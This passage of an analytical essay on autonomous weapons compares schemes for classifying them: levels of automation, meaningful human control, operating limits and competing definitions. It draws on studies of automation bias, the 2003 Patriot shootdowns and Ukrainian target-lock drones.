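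The pattern was strongest where automation went beyond analyzing information to choosing the action. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the score for normal performance rose to 0.68 and the score for taking over after a breakdown fell to −0.90. In a weapon system, the boundary would lie between software that shows an operator where vehicles are and software that recommends which one to attack. But only two of the six experiments measured how people coped with a breakdown, so very little evidence supports the −0.90 score. The rankings also show only the direction of an effect, so a score of −0.34 doesn't mean that performance fell by 34 percent.

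Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms in nuclear power plants, doubted that the effect applies to professionals. In their response to Kaber, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments included participants who were not students, and that those four gave the model little support. Controllers and pilots have years of training and work in teams, while a student participant may have only just learned the task.

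*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the researchers' own test, in which licensed operating crews followed realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with automation, although it had been predicted to fall. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how the crews handled failures. Their earlier paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), describes a 2002 experiment with a similar result, in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without measurably worsening performance when something failed. For that paper, they also tried to assign levels of automation to six realistic scenarios from an older study, and found that almost any classification was possible, depending on how they counted the activity of the automatic devices.

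The reply to the 2020 paper is important for anyone who wants to apply the paper's result to weapons. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue that the automation in the simulator never failed. The software guided crews through a test of the plant's pressure-relief system, and the fault was a valve that didn't close. Because the software still worked, it is not surprising that it helped crews deal with the valve. The critics also object that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference, and that, to measure awareness, operators were asked which readings were important rather than what the readings were. They add that operators' ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did fit the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their skeptical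 conclusion.

The objection about the valve is the strongest one for weapons because the danger in targeting is software that proposes the wrong target, and the simulator experiment had no equivalent. Its results are a good reason not to assume that trained crews behave like students, but they don't show that a trained crew will notice a bad recommendation.

### Approving a machine's choice of target

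Sharkey relies on a 2006 study by Mary Cummings of an interface for supervising and reassigning Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate. This is direct evidence against level 3, but it comes from a single interface, and other approval systems may not have the same problem.

More recent work suggests that people can be swayed even by random advice. In two experiments published in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, briefly showed people images of targets marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to identify one and decide whether to kill. A robot gave its opinion before they made their final decision. It disagreed at random, yet people reversed their identification in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The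 participants were not soldiers in a real chain of command and no lives were at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real operations.

Experience with AI seems to matter too. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, also in 2024, gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little experience trusted it too much, and the bias leveled off among those who knew most. A short familiarization course could therefore make operators worse at catching errors than no course, and a longer one might help. Militaries publish few trials with their own crews and weapons, so it is hard to check whether either pattern holds for them.

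### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents in the Iraq war show such errors in combat. On March 23, 2003, an American Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the signal that should have identified it as friendly didn't register. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the Patriot crew couldn't easily exchange information with other units. British investigators found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile.

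Sharkey, who dates the shootdowns to 2004, uses them as examples of what happens when operators have only a fast veto. This description fits the second accident better than the first. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the crew that shot down the Tornado in the first accident had to authorize the launch, so a human was in the loop. The other battery was in automatic firing mode and launched after an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. Under both kinds of supervision, a wrong classification led to a launch.

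A 2005 Defense Science Board review found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. The Army had prepared them for heavy missile attacks, but the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles in a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. When friendly flights so outnumber missiles, even rare errors can make up a large share of the alarms an operator has to approve. If every sortie had come within view of a Patriot, and the software had mistaken just one in 10,000 for a missile, there would have been about four false alarms and nine real ones, so almost a third of the alarms would have been false.

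The two accidents show that trained professionals can follow a wrong classification, a situation missing from the nuclear simulator. They can't establish how often supervision fails, because nobody has a comparable count of the mistakes that Patriot crews caught. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, but that only helps if they also have a source of information other than the software that made the mistake.

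### What "meaningful human control" adds

A person can approve an attack by pressing a button and still have almost no influence over it. Campaigners wanted a term for the control missing in such cases, and in 2013 the British advocacy group Article 36 began calling for *meaningful human control*. The word "meaningful" shifts attention from the person's formal role to what they know and can do. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* reports that most participants in the Geneva talks agree that human control should amount to more than a chance to abort at the last moment.

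Sharkey gives one of the more exact versions. He would require a commander or operator to

1. have full awareness of the target area when starting a specific attack
2. be able to notice changes since the attack was planned, and respond to them
3. take an active mental part in the attack
4. have time to consider the target, whether the attack is necessary, and whom else it might harm
5. have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly

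The conditions can be tested on two hypothetical cases. In the first, an operator has three seconds to approve an attack on a vehicle that software has marked on a screen. In the second, a commander spends a day studying an area before launching a radar-seeking munition that cannot be recalled.

| | Operator with three seconds | Commander with a day |
|---|---|---|
| Loop position | In | Out |
| Awareness of the area | Only what the camera shows | Good, but out of date by the time of the attack |
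| Noticing changes | Barely | No |
| Active part in the attack | Doubtful | Only before launch |
| Time to consider | No | Yes |
| Means of stopping it | Yes, by withholding approval | No |

Neither case passes, and they fail in different ways. Judged by their positions in the loop, the operator had much more control than the commander, although the commander did most of the thinking. Much of the argument about meaningful human control is about whether careful decisions before launch can make up for having no control afterwards. Sharkey's conditions imply that they can't. Someone who thinks they sometimes can would want to know how tightly the commander limited the munition's area, targets and flight time.

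The most common objection to "meaningful human control" is that the phrase is too vague, and its supporters concede much of this. Roff and Moyes (2016) list "meaningful human control over what?" among the open questions, and note that Article 36 means control over individual attacks while others use the phrase differently. States have proposed keeping control over weapons, critical functions, attacks, the whole targeting process or the final decision. These aren't equivalent, since a government could tightly control a weapon's design and deployment but have no control over where an individual weapon strikes. Roff and Moyes also leave open how far designers can program human control into the machine.

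Amoroso and Tamburrini try to make the idea more precise with "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its tasks. The "then" part sets which of the five levels the law should require for that use. They would require the higher levels of human control by default, partly because an autonomous weapon's behavior is hard to predict. They think a human must always catch malfunctions, be accountable and make the moral decision. Under these rules, a defensive gun firing at missiles over open water could have a lower level of human control than the same gun in a port. The rules would be clearer than a general standard, but states would have to agree on every one.

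Ordinary weapons may not meet the standard either. An artillery crew firing at coordinates 20 kilometers away rarely has full awareness of the target area and can't call back a shell. Roff and Moyes recognize this problem when they ask how far current practice should shape expectations, given that human control already has limits. One could answer that a shell at least goes where someone aimed it, unlike a munition that chooses among targets. That seems right, but Sharkey's list is still stricter than the way armies fight now, and its supporters should say whether they want to change existing practice or only to prevent something worse.

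Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object in *Meaningful Human Command* that the concept assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They note that the expert group in Geneva has switched to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Their alternative borrows from *mission command*, in which a commander states the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and lets subordinates work out the details. This approach is appealing for anyone directing 50 drones, since one person can't give each attack the attention that Sharkey asks for.

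The comparison between machines and human subordinates has a weakness. A lieutenant can recognize that an order no longer serves the commander's purpose, refuse it if it is unlawful, and answer for the result in court. Hepworth and colleagues accept that some principles of mission command apply only partly to machines, and that much depends on the context. A commander who gives a machine as much freedom as a lieutenant must therefore supply in advance the judgment the lieutenant would have used on the spot.

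Bode, by contrast, warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental", giving the appearance of control without affecting the decision, and that attention to the last step distracts from earlier ones such as preparing the data. She prefers to talk about human *agency*, the capacity to make choices and act, which people and machines come to share as they work together. This describes modern targeting well, because other people's choices about data and software have already determined much of what the operator sees on the screen. However, agency is harder to turn into a rule. An inspector can check whether an operator had 17 seconds and a working abort button, but it is much less clear how to measure the agency left to that operator, or whom to hold responsible when dozens of people and several programs contributed to the decision.

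## The task, the machine's complexity and the limits on its use

Two weapons can give their operators the same control but do different jobs, run different software and operate in different places. Scharre and Horowitz treat the task and the machine's complexity as dimensions of autonomy, but they don't include a dimension for operating limits, which restrict a system's use by time, area, target type and surroundings. These limits can affect the outcome as much as the software does, so they need their own dimension.

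### The task and the cost of an error

A supply robot that follows a soldier and a missile that homes in on a ship work in much the same way. Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen, in the full study that followed the Stockholm institute's primer in 2017, explain that each machine steers toward something people have stored in its memory, such as a radio signal or a heat pattern. Neither can pick up a new one once it is under way. If nobody steers either machine and both work under the same limits, they differ mainly in their task. A missile that follows the wrong ship may kill people, whereas a robot that follows the wrong soldier leaves supplies that someone has to fetch.

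The harm an error causes also depends on whether anyone can catch it in time. The Triton, a US Navy surveillance drone, can classify what it sees and zoom in on types of target that interest its operators. If it mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, an analyst on the ground can spot the mistake in the image. A missile with the same recognition software might sink the boat before anyone noticed the error.

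The five areas of function that Boulanin uses (mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability and health management) are only a rough guide to how much harm an error could do. As he and Verbruggen say, navigation usually raises fewer legal and ethical problems than targeting. But their intelligence area includes the threat assessment in Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defense system, which works out where a rocket will land and may suggest letting it fall if nothing there needs protection. A mistake in that calculation could leave a neighborhood undefended. The same area includes the alleged American use of machine learning to search the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. A false match could put an innocent person under suspicion, even though the search itself doesn't fire a weapon. An assessor therefore has to ask who or what will act on a function's output.

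### What the 2017 dataset counted

By April 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen had recorded 381 military systems with at least one autonomous function, in service or under development in 12 countries, most of them major arms producers. They drew on industry guides, press reports, company websites, interviews, scientific articles and YouTube videos. They tried to find three independent sources for each system and color-coded the information by reliability. The dataset has 175 armed systems, 195 unarmed ones and 11 whose status was unclear. More than half (221) are aircraft.

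| Area | Systems | What the machines could do | What they could not yet do reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 277 | Follow waypoints, take off and land | Find a way across unfamiliar, changing ground |
| Targeting | 154 | Match objects to stored patterns and rank them | Tell a civilian from a soldier |
| Intelligence | 56 | Spot intruders, gunfire or explosives | Work out what a person intends |
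| Interoperability | 55 | Share data and move in formation | Fight as a swarm against a capable enemy |
| Health management | 42 | Recharge and detect simple faults | Repair themselves |

A system can appear in several rows. Mobility is the most common area of autonomy overall, but among the armed systems, more have some autonomy in targeting (130) than in mobility (83). Many of these are air-defense weapons, whose autonomy is used only to find and hit incoming threats.

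The targeting row includes 49 systems that could attack without human intervention, 50 that only advised an operator, and 24 scouts, nearly all unarmed, that passed target information to others. For the remaining 31, mostly air-defense systems, the researchers couldn't establish whether the machine could fire by itself. The number that could do so was therefore between 49 and 80.

The dataset includes only systems with an autonomous function, so it can't show what share of the world's weapons are autonomous. It also leaves out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, which would have required a separate study. Boulanin and Verbruggen suspect that the health-management figure is too low, since sales brochures rarely mention such functions. The counts are nine years old and predate most of the small attack drones used in Ukraine. The five areas are still a useful checklist for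 describing a new system, even if the proportions have changed.

### From a fixed trigger to learning in the field

Most machines fall into five broad types of complexity:

- A *fixed trigger* has one condition and one response, like a pressure mine.
- *Rules* combine several conditions. The Phalanx, a naval gun that defends ships against missiles, checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship and whether its speed is within set limits.
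- *Planning* software compares possible actions and picks the one with the best expected result.
- *Learned recognition* uses software that has worked out from examples how to tell one kind of object from another.
- *Learning after deployment* means that the software keeps changing while the system is in use.

One machine can combine several types. A drone might use learned recognition to find a tank and a single fixed rule to dive at it.

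Planning software needs a model of how the world responds to its actions, a way to score the results and a method for searching through the options. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the example of a robot that has to pick up an object. Success might score 1, failure 0, and picking the object up but then dropping it 0.5. Suppose one grip succeeds 60 percent of the time and otherwise drops the object, while another succeeds 70 percent of the time and otherwise fails to lift it. The expected scores are

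first grip: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

second grip: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The robot uses the first grip. If its programmers had scored a drop as 0, the first grip would have scored 0.6 and the robot would have used the second. The machine finds the action that is best according to the scores people choose.

Developers typically train recognition software by showing it thousands of labeled pictures, rather than by writing down what a tank looks like. The software adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. An engineer who inspects those numbers usually can't tell which features the software relies on. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite two experiments in which such software made strange errors. In one, a change too small for people to notice made a program label a picture of a lion as a library. In the other, programs identified objects with more than 99 percent confidence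 in images that meant nothing to people. As of 2017, armed forces had used machine learning in targeting only for experiments. By 2026 it was in use well beyond the laboratory, notably in software for Ukrainian drones.

A complex machine's behavior is harder to predict partly because testers have more situations to cover. A controller with ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 possible input combinations, and testers can try them all. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion. A camera image has far more possible values, so testers can try only a sample and have to assume that battlefield conditions will resemble it. If the software keeps learning after deployment, the tests covered only an earlier version of it.

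A more complex weapon can have a more predictable effect. For example, two missiles might search the same stretch of sea for a warship, with the same time limit and no link to an operator. One flies at the largest source of heat it finds. The other compares the shape of each ship with stored three-dimensional models and ignores those that don't match, which is roughly how Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms company, describes its Naval Strike Missile. The heat-seeking missile is easier to explain, but its users can't predict what it will hit unless they know about every ship in the area. The shape-matching missile is more likely to hit the kind of ship its users intended, as long as the recognition works. Kongsberg puts the chance of an accidental attack on a civilian ship at close to zero, but this is the manufacturer's own claim, and an enemy would have good reason to disguise its warships.

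A machine's complexity is also separate from its independence. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret, can require an operator to unlock and fire the gun, let the operator override it, or work with no supervision. Its cameras and recognition software are the same in all three modes.

### Operating limits

The Phalanx can fire at fast boats as well as missiles, but its land-based version, the Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen think the main reason is that mistaken attacks and harm to bystanders are more likely on land. The two guns have much the same task, complexity and supervision, but differ mainly in the limits on what they may shoot at.

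A simple calculation shows how much such limits can matter. Suppose a drone with learned recognition mistakes one civilian truck in 100 for a military one. If it examines n civilian trucks, its mistakes are independent of each other and no real target turns up first, then

chance of at least one wrong match = 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

Over a closed military area, the drone might see two civilian trucks in a ten-minute search, which gives a chance of about 2 percent. If its users let it search for ten hours, it would see 120 trucks at the same rate, and the chance would rise to about 70 percent without any change to the drone itself.

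The ten-minute drone is much more complex than an anti-vehicle mine on a public road, but its users can foresee its effects better because they have restricted when and where it works. The mine goes off under anything heavy enough. If 50 heavy vehicles pass each day in random order and only one is military, the mine has a 98 percent chance of destroying a civilian vehicle.

The figure of one mistake in 100 is reliable only if the area resembles the one where engineers tested the drone. Target-recognition software does well in good weather against a plain background, but makes many more false detections in clutter or bad weather. If the error rate rose to one in 20, the chance of a wrong match in the ten-minute search would be about 10 percent. Narrow limits therefore help by reducing the number of trucks the drone sees and by making it easier to test under the conditions it will face.

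Users can limit how long a weapon searches and confine it to a mapped area, such as one valley. But a commander can only estimate how many civilians will be there, and the estimate gets worse the longer the weapon stays active. Air-defense crews reduce this problem by entering the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the system, which uses them to mark zones where it is safe to fire. Ground forces rarely have such good information about the movements of people on a road.

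A limit on where a system may operate can also fail. Many unmanned systems find their position by GPS, so an enemy who sends false signals might lead a drone out of its permitted area while its software still shows it inside.

### Roff's three headings

Heather Roff, a specialist in military ethics, published a survey of autonomous weapons at Arizona State University in 2016. Boulanin and Verbruggen refer readers to it for the guided munitions they left out. Roff's index rates weapons under three headings, which broadly cover whether a weapon moves by itself (mobility), whether it finds and picks out targets (direction), and whether it plans, sets goals or adapts (determination).

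The headings help explain why people can disagree about whether a weapon is advanced. A long-range missile may navigate and recognize a target very well but be unable to choose its own goals. Most targeting software in the 2017 dataset would score low on determination, because it could only look for types of target that people had chosen beforehand and couldn't learn new ones in the field. A weapon could therefore be very dangerous while having almost none of what a philosopher would call autonomy.

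However, the headings mix two dimensions. Mobility and direction are mostly tasks, while determination is closer to complexity. None of the three describes the operating limits or whether an operator has to approve an attack. Adding them up would also raise the problem of weights again.

### A definition based on internal states

Complexity also matters to how people define an autonomous weapon. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) examined 12 definitions from states and international organizations. Only the French and Chinese definitions mentioned learning. Taddeo and Blanchard considered this a serious gap, because a weapon that adapts is less predictable and makes it harder to assign responsibility. They also thought that some governments set the threshold for autonomy too high. Britain, for example, required a system to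 understand "higher-level intent", which no machine could do.

Their own definition depends on the difference between a machine's internal states and its transition rules. For example, a munition's states might be searching, tracking and diving, and one of its transition rules might be to switch from searching to tracking when a radar signal matches a stored pattern by at least 90 percent. Making that switch changes the munition's state, whereas lowering the threshold to 80 percent because of what it had encountered in flight would change the rule itself.

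Under the definition, an autonomous weapon system is an artificial agent that

1. can change its internal states to pursue a goal in changing surroundings, without another agent's direct intervention
2. can identify, select or attack a target without such intervention
3. has the purpose, when deployed, of using kinetic force against a person or a physical object.

The weapon *may* also be able to change its own transition rules. Human control is a separate matter, so the weapon can have a person in, on or out of the loop. Taddeo and Blanchard exclude landmines, which they think react to a trigger but don't pursue a goal.

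That boundary is less clear than they suggest. A mine that switches itself off after 30 days changes its state without human intervention, although it is barely more sophisticated than an ordinary mine. The word "or" in the second condition also makes the definition broad, since a missile that homes in on a target chosen by a pilot arguably attacks without further intervention.

### The case against it, and a reply

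Lundgren and Wood, in their draft of November 2026, use this definition as their main example of a "demanding" view that excludes too many weapons. Some of their objections are strong. Under this definition, a drone that carries missiles would stop being an autonomous weapon whenever its users sent it only to take pictures, and would become one again if they ordered a strike mid-flight. A self-driving car would become an autonomous weapon if an insurgent rammed it into a gate, though it seems better to say that the insurgent used the car *as* a weapon. They also note that a weapon "able to" find targets loses that ability when it breaks down, so a strict reader could exempt a faulty weapon from regulation.

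Whether the objection to "kinetic force" holds depends on what the definition is for. The term leaves out weapons that jam radios or attack computer networks, which matter a great deal in modern war. But a treaty about machines that kill people might reasonably leave them out, and Taddeo and Blanchard chose the restriction deliberately.

The objection to "artificial agent" is weaker. Lundgren and Wood argue that agency implies moral responsibility, which would limit the definition to science fiction, and that the phrase might also cover human clones. Taddeo and Blanchard take the term from computer science, where an agent is roughly anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. They could have used a less confusing word, but their meaning is clear from the text.

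Lundgren and Wood's most serious objection is that the definition isn't neutral. They argue that no state could lawfully use a weapon that rewrites its own programming, because nobody could test it properly or be sure of its effects. If a weapon must learn in this way to count as autonomous, then the definition makes every autonomous weapon illegal and leaves nothing to debate.

The best reply to Lundgren and Wood is that Taddeo and Blanchard don't require learning. They write that a weapon "may also be endowed" with the ability to change its rules, and that both rule-based and learning systems can count as autonomous. Lundgren and Wood also object to the ability to change internal states, but this ability is ordinary. An air-defense system changes its internal state when it stops searching and starts tracking, and armed forces have tested and used such systems for decades. The charge therefore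 doesn't hold against the definition as written. It has more force against later papers by Taddeo and Blanchard, which, according to Lundgren and Wood, criticize autonomous weapons on the assumption that they keep learning in the field.

If learning is optional, however, the clause about it does not affect which weapons qualify. It serves only as a reminder to check whether a weapon learns, and learning could just as well be a separate label.

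### Lundgren and Wood's modules

Lundgren and Wood propose this kind of labeling, with a base definition and modules added to suit the purpose. In the base definition, an autonomous weapon system is a machine-based weapon system that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time, provided it is working properly. "Machine-based" excludes animals, which the US definition doesn't clearly do. During the Second World War, Americans studied whether bats could carry incendiary devices into Japan, where the bats would have chosen their own roosts. A broken weapon still meets the definition because the definition only requires that it could do these things when working properly.

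Mentioning "identify" separately also helps address Roff's objection that the US wording, "select and engage", leaves it unclear whether the machine also detects the target or a person does that first.

Lundgren and Wood want the base definition to be neutral in three ways. It shouldn't prejudge whether the weapons are acceptable, whether they already exist, or what armies will use them for. They then suggest ten modules:

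| Modules | What they record |
|---|---|
| Level of autonomy | How independent the machine is, and whether it can change its own program |
| Functions | Which steps of the targeting cycle it performs |
| Lethality | Whether its designers meant it to kill |
| Target class | People or objects |
| Movement | Whether it can move, which affects its use in attack or defense |
| Swarming | Whether it works in a group |
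| Type of effect (four modules) | Kinetic or explosive force, electronic warfare, cyberattack, or influence on what people think |

A diplomat who wanted to restrict sentry guns could use the modules to describe a stationary, anti-personnel weapon, designed to be lethal, that finds and engages people by itself. An engineer writing test requirements for the same gun could leave out lethality and specify whether the software learns. Their definitions would differ, but they could see exactly where, which is better than arguing over the word "autonomous".

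The scheme has some gaps. The first module requires "autonomy of level n" but lets users choose the scale, so the old disputes about levels could recur. The functions module, which is supposed to narrow the base definition, can also widen it. In Lundgren and Wood's example, the chosen functions replace "identify, select, and engage". If someone entered only "track", a missile that follows a target chosen by a pilot would count as an autonomous weapon, although it does not meet the base definition.

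None of the ten modules covers how long a weapon searches, how large an area it searches or how many civilians are likely to be there, so a drone that searches for ten minutes and an otherwise identical one that searches for ten hours would have the same definition. Lundgren and Wood say that their list is incomplete, so users could add a module for operating limits. Anyone writing rules for such weapons probably should add one.

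Modules also won't stop a government from picking a definition that excludes its own weapons. Lundgren and Wood sensibly ask everyone involved to be open about their political aims, but the governments that most need this advice have the least reason to follow it. A modular definition would at least make it easier for others to see what a government had left out.

### How independent the dimensions are

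The pairs of systems above show that a designer can often, but not always, change one dimension without changing the others. Some tasks require a minimum level of complexity. A fixed trigger, for example, can't plan a route. The limit on target type also depends on the recognition software. In practice, an order to attack only armored vehicles permits attacks on anything the software classifies as an armored vehicle. If the software keeps learning after launch, the limit can shift even though nobody has changed the order. Limits on time and area don't have this problem, because a clock and a navigation system can enforce them without the recognition software.

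Other dimensions are independent in principle but go together in practice:

- *Task and human role.* Active protection systems shoot down rockets and missiles just before they hit a tank. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, a system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fired it from at least 400 meters away. No person could approve each shot in that time, and all 17 models in the dataset perform the whole sequence by themselves.
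- *Surroundings and complexity.* An aircraft can often get by with waypoints and a way to avoid collisions. A ground vehicle has to deal with ditches, walls and people, so it needs either better software or a detailed map of a place that doesn't change much.
- *Recognition and human role.* Sentry guns can detect a person but generally can't tell a soldier from a civilian. The Super aEgis II originally had only a fully autonomous mode, and its maker added the others because potential buyers worried about mistakes. According to the company, all its customers then chose the mode in which a person has to fire.
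- *Independence and limits.* Most of the 49 systems that could attack by themselves defended a ship, a base or a vehicle against incoming projectiles. Loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons known to find and attack targets by themselves, and people set their search area, flight time and target type beforehand.

In the 2017 dataset, the weapons with the most freedom to fire often had fairly simple software and narrow limits on their use. A ladder of levels would suggest the opposite, since it implies that machines gain independence as they become more sophisticated.

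Most weapons in the 2017 dataset that attack without human approval have narrow limits on their use, but armed forces could change this pattern quickly. Jamming in Ukraine has given both sides a reason to build small drones that can finish an attack without a radio link, over land where there may be clutter and civilians. These drones could have much wider limits, so the lack of human approval is not a reliable sign that a weapon's use is narrowly limited.

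## Seven weapons compared under the different schemes

The seven weapons compared here are an anti-personnel mine, a radar-homing air-to-air missile, the Phalanx ship-defense gun, the Harpy loitering munition, the remotely piloted MQ-9 Reaper, a Ukrainian attack drone that locks onto its target for the last stretch of its flight, and the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft. The Air Force has not yet chosen the main software supplier for this last weapon, a jet.

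A fair comparison has to count the same things as part of each weapon. Scharre and Horowitz include the munition, whatever launches it, the sensors, the process for picking targets and the communications links. An entry for the Reaper therefore covers the aircraft, its missiles and its crew's procedures.

### The mine and the homing missile

A soldier lays and arms an anti-personnel mine, and ideally records where it is. Its only function after that is to explode when someone steps on it or pulls a tripwire. Some mines switch themselves off after a set period, while others stay dangerous for decades.

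Scharre and Horowitz note that discussions of autonomous weapons usually leave out mines. A mine is simple and therefore predictable, and whoever placed it knows where it will go off, though not whom it will hit. They acknowledge that this holds only while someone keeps accurate records and controls the ground. The mine must also stay where it was placed. When a ship passes the PMK-2, a sea mine that Russia and China had in service in 2015, the mine opens a capsule and releases a torpedo that chases the ship. Scharre and Horowitz think this makes it more like a loitering munition than a mine. As with other mines, no person chooses the PMK-2's target, but the weapon can move farther.

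A fighter pilot who fires a radar-homing missile at long range usually can't see the target. A computer displays a radar contact, and the pilot judges it by its altitude, its speed, its answer to an electronic friend-or-foe signal and the wider situation. If the missile locks on before launch, the aircraft gives it data on that target. If it locks on after launch, it has no data on the aircraft the pilot had in mind. It flies to a point in the sky, switches on its seeker and searches for anything that matches its parameters. The pilot therefore has to arrange the shot so that only the intended targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

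A missile that averaged 1 km per second would take a minute to reach an aircraft 60 km away, and in Scharre and Horowitz's example the pilot can't recall it during that time. They still count the human as in the loop because a person decided which target, or which specific group of targets, to attack. Including groups makes the category looser, since a pilot may fire several missiles at a formation without deciding which missile hits which aircraft. Four aircraft flying together are clearly a group, but Scharre and Horowitz don't say how large or scattered a group can be before the pilot is choosing an area rather than specific targets.

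### Phalanx and Harpy

A warship's crew turns the Phalanx on and picks its mode. The gun then applies its rules about an object's course and speed, and the crew can adjust the speed limits by hand. An operator has to approve each engagement in one mode, while in the other the gun fires by itself and the operator can only stop it. A crew might leave the gun in this second mode for hours, although a single engagement takes seconds. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that guns of this kind normally run in the second mode because they are a ship's last defense, but they found too little public information to compare how navies use them.

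Close-range guns like this rarely have the friend-or-foe equipment that larger missile-defense systems often use. Friendly aircraft therefore depend on the gun's rules about a target's speed and course, and on a crew that knows when to switch it off. The crew is on the same ship, which helps because, as Scharre and Horowitz point out, people next to a weapon can shut down the hardware if the software fails or someone hacks it.

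Requiring human approval doesn't always prevent a mistake. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to reports that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly detected that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress, took it for a fighter descending to attack. The error began with the crew, not with the software as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

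After people launch a Harpy, it searches its preset area without an operator. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that munitions of this type can also carry rules for ranking targets, so one that doesn't find its preferred kind of radar moves on to a secondary kind. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find no target. The original Harpy can fly for more than two and a half hours, and the later Harpy NG can loiter for nine.

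The original Harpy can only attack without an operator. The Harpy NG and another successor, the Harop, can also work with an operator who follows the attack through a camera and can call it off until a few seconds before impact. Under the definitions used here, an operator who can only abort is on the loop, although Boulanin and Verbruggen describe this as having a human in the loop. Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop with an operator in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, when it hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers. Someone who knew only that the Harop *can* attack by itself would have misclassified those strikes.

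### The Reaper

A pilot and a sensor operator on the ground control a Reaper throughout its mission. Missions can last about 20 hours, so crews work in shifts. The pilot can fly by hand, but on a long transit usually gives the autopilot a route to follow or an altitude to hold. Newer versions can also take off and land automatically. If the radio link fails, the aircraft follows a preset route until contact returns. People look for targets, decide whether to attack and fire the weapons.

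The crew also keeps some control after launch. A laser-guided missile steers toward a spot of laser light that the sensor operator holds on the target. If a child walks into view and enough time remains, the operator can move the spot to empty ground. The fighter pilot in the earlier example has no such option after firing, although a human is in the loop for choosing the target in both cases.

A Reaper can fly itself for most of a mission, but it still needs pilots because someone has to watch it throughout. According to the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*, the Air Force needed 1,750 pilots for 65 round-the-clock drone patrols, or about 27 for each. Predators and Reapers flew most of those patrols.

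### Ukrainian drones that lock on

Many small Ukrainian attack drones have a target lock, which steers the drone over the last stretch toward a target the pilot has marked on the screen. It works even without the radio link, which pilots often lose just before impact because the drone drops behind a hill or Russian jamming gets stronger.

The most detailed public evidence concerns the TFL-1, a guidance module from The Fourth Law, the company with the five-level development plan. According to Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Le Monde, the module takes over for the last 400 to 500 meters, which would take 14 to 18 seconds at 100 km/h. About 20 brigades were using it by November 2025.

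One unit's first 10 launches, which were tests, all hit their marked targets, including some beyond radio contact. A pilot in another unit, the 412th Nemesis brigade, said that about half of 20 launches succeeded. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If "about half" means 10, and all 30 launches had the same odds of success, the probability that the first unit would get 10 of the 20 hits in its 10 launches is about 0.6 percent. The second unit probably faced harder conditions or counted success differently. Its figure is the better guide to how the module performs in practice because it comes from combat.

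The manufacturers claim much more. 24tv.ua's *Украинский FPV-дрон с ИИ научился проводить атаки даже после потери связи* covers the Kolibri 10 Advance, a TFL-1-equipped drone that Ukraine approved for military purchase in July 2026. Its makers say that an operator can lock on from up to 1 km away, that the module can follow a vehicle moving at 80 km/h, and that missions become two to four times as effective, but they published no details of how they measured effectiveness. Another manufacturer repeats the effectiveness figure in *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified*, from the same month, and says that the module "guarantees a precise strike" even if the link fails completely, which is hard to believe given the Nemesis brigade's results.

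The claim of a two- to fourfold gain could still be true. If half of launches with the module succeed, the claim implies that 12 to 25 percent succeed without it, but neither unit gave a figure for drones without the module. Units keep buying it, but that doesn't prove the claim either, because the module costs $50 to $100, no more than a tenth of the price of a typical drone. At that price, it lowers the cost per hit even if it only raises the success rate from 25 to 28 percent, far less than the makers promise.

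Accounts agree more about who picks the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th regiment, told Business Insider that a person identifies the target by eye and marks it before the software takes over. In the same interview, relayed in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, he said that people play a significant part in every system now deployed, above all in choosing the target. He is well placed to know, but he can't speak for every unit, and Ukraine has reasons to stress human control.

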